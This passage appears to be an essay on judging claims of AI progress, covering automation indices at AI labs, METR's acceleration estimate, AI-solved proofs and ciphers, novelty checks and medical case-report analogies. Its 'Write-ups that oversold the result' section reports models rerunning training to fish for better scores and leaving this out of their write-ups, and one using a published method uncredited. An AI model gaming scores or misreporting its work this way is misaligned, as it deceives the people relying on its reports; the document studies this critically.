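A large increase in code need not mean much progress. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code and half deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If every line still needed as much of that other work, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code they produce. An eightfold increase means that people now give each line much less attention. AI may have taken over some of the reviewing and testing, or the extra code may matter less.

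Redwood Research guessed that if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, the productivity gain for engineers would be less than 2 times, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of very low-value code. A 90% share would mean a tenfold gain only if the remaining 10% was code that people would have written anyway and took a tenth of the time.

The share of code written by AI also doesn't show how much humans were involved. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A company could give a very different impression by publishing only one of those facts.

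### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index meant to capture more than code, along with figures on the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no people needed). At level 4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise.

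凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
2. It organised them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI was involved.
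4. A separate Claude model used the findings to assign a level.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

The index improves on the staff surveys because it covers thousands of tasks, uses a published scale, and doesn't ask anyone to imagine working without AI. But Claude does most of the judging. If Claude's notes in the records exaggerate its part in a task, another Claude model may accept them. A Claude rater could also mistake a user's silence for success, as the model that METR used on coding transcripts tended to do.

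To validate the index, Anthropic would need ratings that don't come from Claude. It could take a random sample of the tasks, ask the people who did them to rate them without seeing Claude's answers, and have another company's model rate the same records. Agreement between two Claude models would be much weaker evidence, since they may make the same mistakes.

The rise from 1% to 26% may also overstate how much Claude improved. The measure counts tasks above a threshold, so a modest improvement could push many tasks past it at once if they were all just below it. The choice of tasks could have added to the rise too. The list came from July's records, and if Anthropic used the same list to rate February, it included work that people took on only because Claude had become good at it.

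The 26% figure also can't be converted directly into a speedup. Suppose it were a share of staff time, and Claude reduced that time to zero without helping with anything else. Staff would finish the same work in 74% of the time, a speedup of 1.35 times. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with most other tasks, or lower, because people still spend time supervising the tasks it leads.

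### A different report from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal index of model capabilities rose at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and organisational investment.

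A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, meaning that AI helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors.

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a company could need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. A steady index shows that progress didn't speed up, but not how fast it would have been without AI. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer work in mind, or may have been more enthusiastic in an interview than the company was in a technical report.

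DeepMind's finding is useful because the company could have gained attention by announcing the opposite. But it is still a self-report, and DeepMind may not want regulators to think its AI is building itself. The finding also covers only DeepMind, and Anthropic's staff may be getting more out of their tools.

### What outsiders found in OpenAI's code

Outsiders can study a company's engineers without the company's help if the work is public. Epoch AI analysed the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from April 2025 to June 2026. It used three language models from different companies to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each of 7,524 pull requests. It then took the middle estimate for each pull request and added up the hours for each day that each of 41 core contributors worked.

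| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours' work | At least 24 hours' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (part) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (part) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do 24 hours of unaided work in a day, so the last column should count days when AI helped a great deal. The share of such days rose unevenly from 2% to 8%. The 2% was only two days out of 101, and the share was lower in the next two quarters. The increase in 2026 is better supported, with about 69 such days in the latest quarter.

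The estimated hours of work are less certain than their trend. The three models ranked the pull requests by size in nearly the same order, but for a typical one the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimate is double the true time, a day estimated at 24 hours of work contained 12, which a determined person can do without AI.

Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. The data cover software engineering on one product rather than research. But they don't rely on OpenAI employees' reports of how productive they felt, and they support the claim that the most productive days at an AI company have changed since late 2025.

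### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

An evaluator can learn more if the company gives it access to staff and internal data. For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team worked at Anthropic, where it conducted about fifteen staff interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training runs and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis.

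METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

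The figure depended on METR's choices. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not carry over to messier work.

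METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that implies the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training runs did not explain the change. But research also uses computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers speed up has good reason to buy more computing power. Applying Greenblatt's formula with that extra computing power, he estimates that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. Part of this disagreement is about which effects to attribute to AI. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, one could fairly credit AI with some of its effect.

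The result also shows that sceptics can discount such reports too much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic had published higher estimates in its later system cards, at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 in a Haiku card. METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher still, partly because it included unreleased models. These estimates come from trends in test scores, not a vote among staff, so outsiders can examine them more easily.

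METR's finding doesn't confirm that staff were four times as productive in March. Greenblatt's formula predicts that a fourfold to fivefold acceleration would roughly double progress, but a smaller acceleration combined with more computing power could also double it.

### Better surveys and better access

Companies will probably keep surveying their staff, because a survey takes a few days and can cover a model that nobody outside has used. METR reviewed the 16-person survey and recommends some easy changes. It says companies should let respondents give any probability, or at least offer an answer such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)". They should also word the questions neutrally, ask more people, and report how long respondents had used the model and with what access. METR also suggests tracking signs that may change earlier than staff opinion, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending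 on research inputs.

Greenblatt would rather have answers from a few people who understand exactly what the question means than from an unbiased sample of staff. A company could do both by surveying widely and separately reporting the answers of those who have studied the question. He also wants companies to publish the exact question and how long people spent on it. If a company thinks the survey was too hasty to mean much, in his view it should say so or leave the survey out. He would prefer a third party to run the interviews, with the same questions at every company.

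Staff opinion is also easier to interpret alongside other measures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) combines its researchers' views of AI with data on how much they use agents, how they spend their time, how much code they change, how many experiments they run and how quickly the company's models improve. If researchers report a large gain from AI while the number of experiments and the models' rate of improvement stay flat, the company needs to explain the discrepancy.

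Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations. They would have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams to internal processes, systems and data, and would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the automation index. With that access, they could choose which staff to question and which claims to check, including modest ones.

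The terms on which evaluators publish will matter as much as the evidence they can see. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the review of the 16-person survey but did not use it, and METR said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

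## When a few cases are enough

A claim that a model can do something at least once is often much easier to judge than a claim about the pace of research, because anyone with the right skills can inspect the result. Outside evaluators needed weeks inside Anthropic to judge how fast its research was moving. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 refuted the Jacobian conjecture, an idea from 1939 about when a polynomial map can be reversed, with a single map in a post of 216 characters. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* points out that one valid counterexample is enough to disprove a conjecture, so it makes no difference how many useless maps Fable 5 suggested first or how many other conjectures it failed to settle.

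One verified success proves an existence claim in the same way, however many failures went unreported. But selection can come back in through the checking. Suppose a model can't do a task at all, people make *N* attempts, and each wrong answer has a probability *f* of passing the check. The chance that at least one wrong answer passes is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

With 10,000 attempts and a check that misses one error in a thousand, at least one wrong answer is almost certain to pass. If the check misses one in a billion, the chance is about 0.001%. The check therefore has to be stricter when more people are trying.

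A calculation is a better check than an opinion, including a model's. minimaxir (2026) asked a range of models whether the Jacobian counterexample was valid. Seven confirmed it, but five rejected it, wrongly arguing that a certain determinant was not constant. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the Erdős catalogue, complained to Quanta Magazine about 100- to 200-page papers that an AI has written and checked and no human has read. Such a paper may be right, but its existence is very little evidence that it is.

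Knowing that a result is correct still leaves open whether someone had already published it, who supplied the idea, whether the system cheated, and how many attempts and how much help it took. If the answer to one of these questions is unfavorable, a weaker claim usually still holds.

### A counterexample that a computer checked

An operator is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles, here complex and separable) has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page proof, found by an internal Claude model, that the answer is no because it constructs an operator without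 such a subspace.

Experts had been wrong about this problem before. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recalls that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer in 2013 and withdrew it after a gap came to light within days. Anthropic also published its proof in Lean, so a computer could check every step. Someone could cheat in Lean by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom, but this proof uses only the three standard axioms.

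Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Anthropic acknowledged this and listed differences between the Lean version and the paper, such as the sense in which each obtains the operator as a limit. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) therefore traced every term in the formal statement back to its basic definition and confirmed that it describes the Hilbert-space problem. The auditors also rebuilt the proof and ran it through three separate checkers. When they deleted the word "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, the proof stopped working.

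The answer was also new. Per Enflo and Charles Read had found counterexamples in the 1980s, but only in Banach spaces, which are more general. Claude had help with the idea. On 5 November it read a construction from an OpenAI result of the previous month, which dealt with a more modest version of the problem. OpenAI's construction kept the blocks of its operator apart, while Claude's linked copies of a block through small perturbations. Claude had the proof nine days later, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and helped improve the writing. The evidence supports the claim that a model can settle a famous problem by adapting recent work, but not that Claude started from nothing.

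The resources used to prove a theorem matter to anyone hoping to get a similar result, though they have no bearing on whether the theorem is true. Anthropic reported that another research version of Claude found a new bound concerning the Riemann zeta function in two sessions, using 31 million output tokens. According to Willison, Claude Mythos Preview worked on an attack on a cipher for 60 hours at an estimated cost of $100,000, and the humans mainly encouraged it not to give up. Costs can vary widely even within one test. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), where expert referees judged AI proofs, running one system cost $10 to $16 on each of four problems, while running another cost between $49 and $951.

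### Old letters that became readable

In autumn 2026 amateurs used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave GPT-6 Astra a two-dozen-line encrypted letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809, and the model solved it in six hours. Tyson (2026), in *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours*, reported that the model had received a single image and a single prompt. Church told AFP that he had needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period, so the idea for the solution is unlikely to have come from him.

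A readable text is strong evidence that a solution is right, and Claude Shannon showed in 1949 how much text it takes. If a cipher has *K* possible keys, the length at which only one sensible reading should remain is about

*U* = log₂*K* / *D*,

where *D* is the redundancy of the language, or roughly how much of each letter a reader could predict from the others. For English it is about 3.2 bits per letter. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! keys, or about 88 bits, so 28 letters are enough. If a cipher has 100 symbols and each can stand for any letter, the key has 470 bits and the solver needs about 150 letters. A wrong key will almost never turn a longer message into a coherent account of troop positions.

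The formula assumes that the solver follows the cipher's rules. A solver who is free to drop letters, respell words or change the key halfway through can find a message in almost anything. Church checked the result over several evenings, then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it. Historical records can provide another check. According to Tech Times UK's *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (2026), a developer called Prinz used the same model to decode a German radio message and matched its contents to naval records from 1918. Such a match is stronger evidence if the solver found the record only after decoding the message.

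The age of a cipher is a poor measure of its difficulty. Church said that historians have more important problems to solve and leave many ciphers unattended, so "unsolved for 217 years" may mean that hardly anyone had tried. The same could be true of many obscure problems in mathematics.

Tomokiyo's list does allow a rough estimate of what share of ciphers AI can solve, because the list existed before people tried the new models on it. He told AFP in October that AI had solved most of its ciphers since mid-September, as The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reported. A cipher counts as solved if anyone succeeded after any number of attempts, so a person trying one cipher once should expect worse odds. Tomokiyo also thought that some of the rest could remain unsolved for years, because there is less relevant data for a model to use.

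### Solutions that someone had already published

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers that Bloom hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post.

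Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, the mathematicians who did the work, described it accurately in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They had given GPT-5 each problem and told it to search for a solution despite the "open" label. They explain that "open" on Bloom's site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched online for a published solution without finding one. Problem 339 came from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, any of which might have contained the answer. GPT-5 Pro found the answer on the first query, from a screenshot.

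The ten cases proved an existence claim, though not the one Weil made. They showed that a model could find solutions that specialists had missed, and sometimes recognise them in papers that stated the result in other terms. Sawhney and Sellke had asked for references and received them, and the false claim of originality was Weil's. Some critics nonetheless blamed the model, including Olson (2025), who wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that it had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. GPT-5 did contribute a new idea to the solution of another problem, number 848.

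People who were trying to be careful have also mistaken known results for new ones. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Erdős problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. They believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

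Barreto and Price's next result, on problem 728, held up. A forum member called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems credited to AI, searched for one and found nothing. Someone also suggested that a human had supplied a key observation, but Barreto said this was a misunderstanding. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes both checks and notes that nobody can prove that no earlier solution exists. Still, a failed search by someone with KoishiChan's record is much better evidence of novelty than one by the person making the claim.

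Earlier solutions to problems that AI seemed to solve first turn up often enough that readers should expect them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) sorts AI contributions to Erdős problems by how much humans did and what the literature already contained. About 60 involved no significant human help and have no known comparable earlier work. About 25 more were in the same category until someone found comparable work, so roughly three in ten of the results that had looked new and autonomous moved into a less impressive one.

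The same mixture can distort a count. A team led by Google DeepMind ran its system on 700 problems marked "open" and reported success on 13, but only four or five of those successes were new solutions, depending on who classifies them. In the rest, the system had found old solutions. Dividing 13 by 700 therefore doesn't give the chance of proving an open problem or of finding a lost paper.

Automated novelty checks don't yet remove the need for someone like KoishiChan. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tested several on 380 research proposals that were disguised copies of published work. One check rejected all 380, but it still rejected 359 after the testers removed the originals from its search pool. It also rejected 96% of ideas that researchers had gone on to publish. A more careful method did much better, so the problem may not last.

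### Write-ups that oversold the result

The person reporting a success may be relying on the model's own account of it. Epoch AI tested such accounts by asking models to invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. The target was the improvement achieved by Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

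GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models had rerun nearly identical training jobs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up didn't mention them.

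The write-ups also described the methods in great detail, though the methods did little. They barely acknowledged the earlier work the methods came from. Owen and Bye found few directly false statements, but someone reading only the write-ups would still have believed in two discoveries that hadn't happened.

The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score of all with a partial version of SDPO. It didn't name the method, although it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". A reader who didn't ask whether the method had already been published would have credited Astra with inventing it.

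Owen and Bye could discover all this because they had the transcripts and could rerun the training. A user with only the finished program and a favorable summary could not have discovered it. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, noted that OpenAI admits in its own system card for Sol that the model sometimes cheats. For any task with a score, it is therefore worth checking whether the model did the work or raised the score without doing it. Anthropic's staff found that their early claims about Mythos Preview shrank for more innocent reasons, but the remedy was also to examine the work.

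### What a reported failure shows

A success can prove that a model is able to do something, but a failure can't prove that it is unable. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* failures and no successes, the highest success rate still compatible with the evidence, at the usual 95% level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

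If a model fails its only attempt at a task, its success rate could still be as high as 95% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), so a single failure rules out almost nothing. That limit falls to 63% after three failures in a row, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. When Epoch AI made extra attempts at Bloom's 68 conjectures, GPT-6 Astra proved two of them in just one of three tries each, so a person who tried either conjecture once would probably have reported that the model couldn't prove it.

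Even a hundred failures are evidence only about the prompt, tools and budget that produced them. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, and that they got further by misleading it into thinking the problem was easier. A user who honestly introduced each problem as unsolved could have accurately reported many failures. A harness can have the same effect, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

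Every failed attempt in Epoch AI's benchmark used up its $300 before producing a verified proof. In the extra attempts, Astra's solutions to three of the conjectures cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so it might have missed them under the normal limit even in a good run. Epoch AI also warns that writing a proof in Lean is almost a separate project from finding one. An OpenAI model's solution to the unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A zero on this benchmark means a model didn't both find a proof and formalise it for $300.

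Unlike most reports of success, reports of failure also go out of date. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the best models went in six months from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. In February, a researcher at Epoch AI tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the leading models averaged 65% on a larger set of the organisation's tasks. The two sets differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but anyone still repeating the February result in October was wrong. A post about a failure is almost useless if it doesn't name the model and the date.

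A failure deserves attention when it comes from skilled people who wanted the model to succeed, tried several approaches, gave it a realistic budget and recorded every attempt. It is more informative if they can also show what went wrong. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, and the model still fell short of the published result. Lack of a good idea therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the model must also have had trouble carrying one out. This evidence is limited to one method and to models that already have successors.

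### What doctors do with single cases

Medicine has long experience with striking stories reported without the total number of patients they came from. In *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series* (2001), the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke argued that such reports are very good at detecting something new but also produce many false alarms. Nobody can design a trial of a side effect that nobody has noticed. In 1961 the obstetrician William McBride wrote a short letter to *The Lancet* about deformities in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. He could not give a reliable rate, but he didn't need one to ask whether other doctors had seen the same.

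Researchers can use a first report that a model has solved an open problem, or has lied about its work, in the same way, to decide what to test. Vandenbroucke also wanted authors to explain why a case is surprising given what is already known, an explanation that most posts about AI leave out.

Paul Glasziou, Iain Chalmers and colleagues argued in *When Are Randomised Trials Unnecessary?* (2007) that some treatments work so quickly and dramatically that bias can't plausibly explain the result. One of their examples is a child with an object stuck in the nose. A parent blows into the child's mouth, and the object pops out within seconds. As a rule of thumb, they suggested that an effect is very likely to be real if the treatment changes the rate of an outcome more than tenfold, compared with a stable background.

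A few claims about AI pass this test because the outcome is plain to see and almost certainly wouldn't have happened without AI. If someone who has never programmed describes an app to an AI and has a working one by evening, their years without making one are a fair guide to what would have happened otherwise. The same is true when AI helps solve a cipher that a codebreaker had worked on for years without success, though less so if the cipher had been lying ignored in an archive. These cases show that AI made the result possible for that person, but they don't show how valuable the app is.

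Most claims about productivity fall far below the threshold in Glasziou and colleagues' rule. A developer who reports a 20% saving, or even a threefold one, could simply have misjudged how long the work would otherwise have taken. Dogan's comparison of one hour with Google's year looks hundreds of times larger than the threshold, but Google spent that year on a different job. The rule applies only when people have observed the background, and Dogan's readers had to imagine it.

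Bloom's catalogue shows how hard the threshold is to reach. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, before the AI rush, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved", or between five and six a month. From the end of October 2025 to early August 2026, the number no longer marked open rose from 420 to 565, or about 16 a month, roughly three times the old rate. Some of the increase may come from newly listed problems that already had solutions, and many more people were taking part. The totals alone wouldn't convince Glasziou and colleagues that AI was responsible. The individual proofs, with their transcripts, are much better evidence.

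Large effects can also mislead in medicine. Tiago Pereira, Ralph Horwitz and John Ioannidis (2012) looked at treatments whose first trials had found very large effects, and found that most of these effects became smaller as more trials followed. Small early studies produce extreme results by luck, and people notice those results.

### Reports that raise an alarm

After thalidomide, governments set up systems to which doctors, and later patients, could report suspected side effects. Britain's Yellow Card scheme began in 1964. Regulators don't use these reports to estimate how often a drug causes harm, because most harms go unreported and nobody knows exactly how many people took the drug. They look for a kind of harm that makes up an unusual share of one drug's reports. The *proportional reporting ratio* is

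PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)],

where *a* is the number of reports of that harm for the drug, *b* is the drug's other reports, and *c* and *d* are the same two counts for all other drugs. Stephen Evans and colleagues proposed in 2001 that regulators should look into a harm with at least three reports and a ratio of at least 2, provided that chance is an unlikely explanation.

The same calculation would work for AI. Suppose a model receives 500 complaints, and 25 of them mention words in the wrong language. If 50 of 10,000 complaints about other models mention the same problem, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.005 = 10. That gives the company a good reason to look for a bug, but it doesn't mean that the model makes the mistake ten times as often, since one popular post could have prompted most of the 25 complaints.

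Several AI schemes collect reports of individual cases. The AI Incident Database gathers accounts of harm, largely from the news. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI models, legal protection for people who look for them in good faith, and a way to alert every company whose models might share the flaw. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, required the state to create a channel through which AI companies and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. None of these can measure how often models fail, and a rise in reports may only mean that more people use AI or have heard of the scheme.

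AI companies have one advantage over drug regulators, because their own servers handled the requests. Once users describe a symptom, a company can search its records and count how often it occurred. Anthropic did this with the misrouted requests that caused some of the complaints about Claude in 2025.
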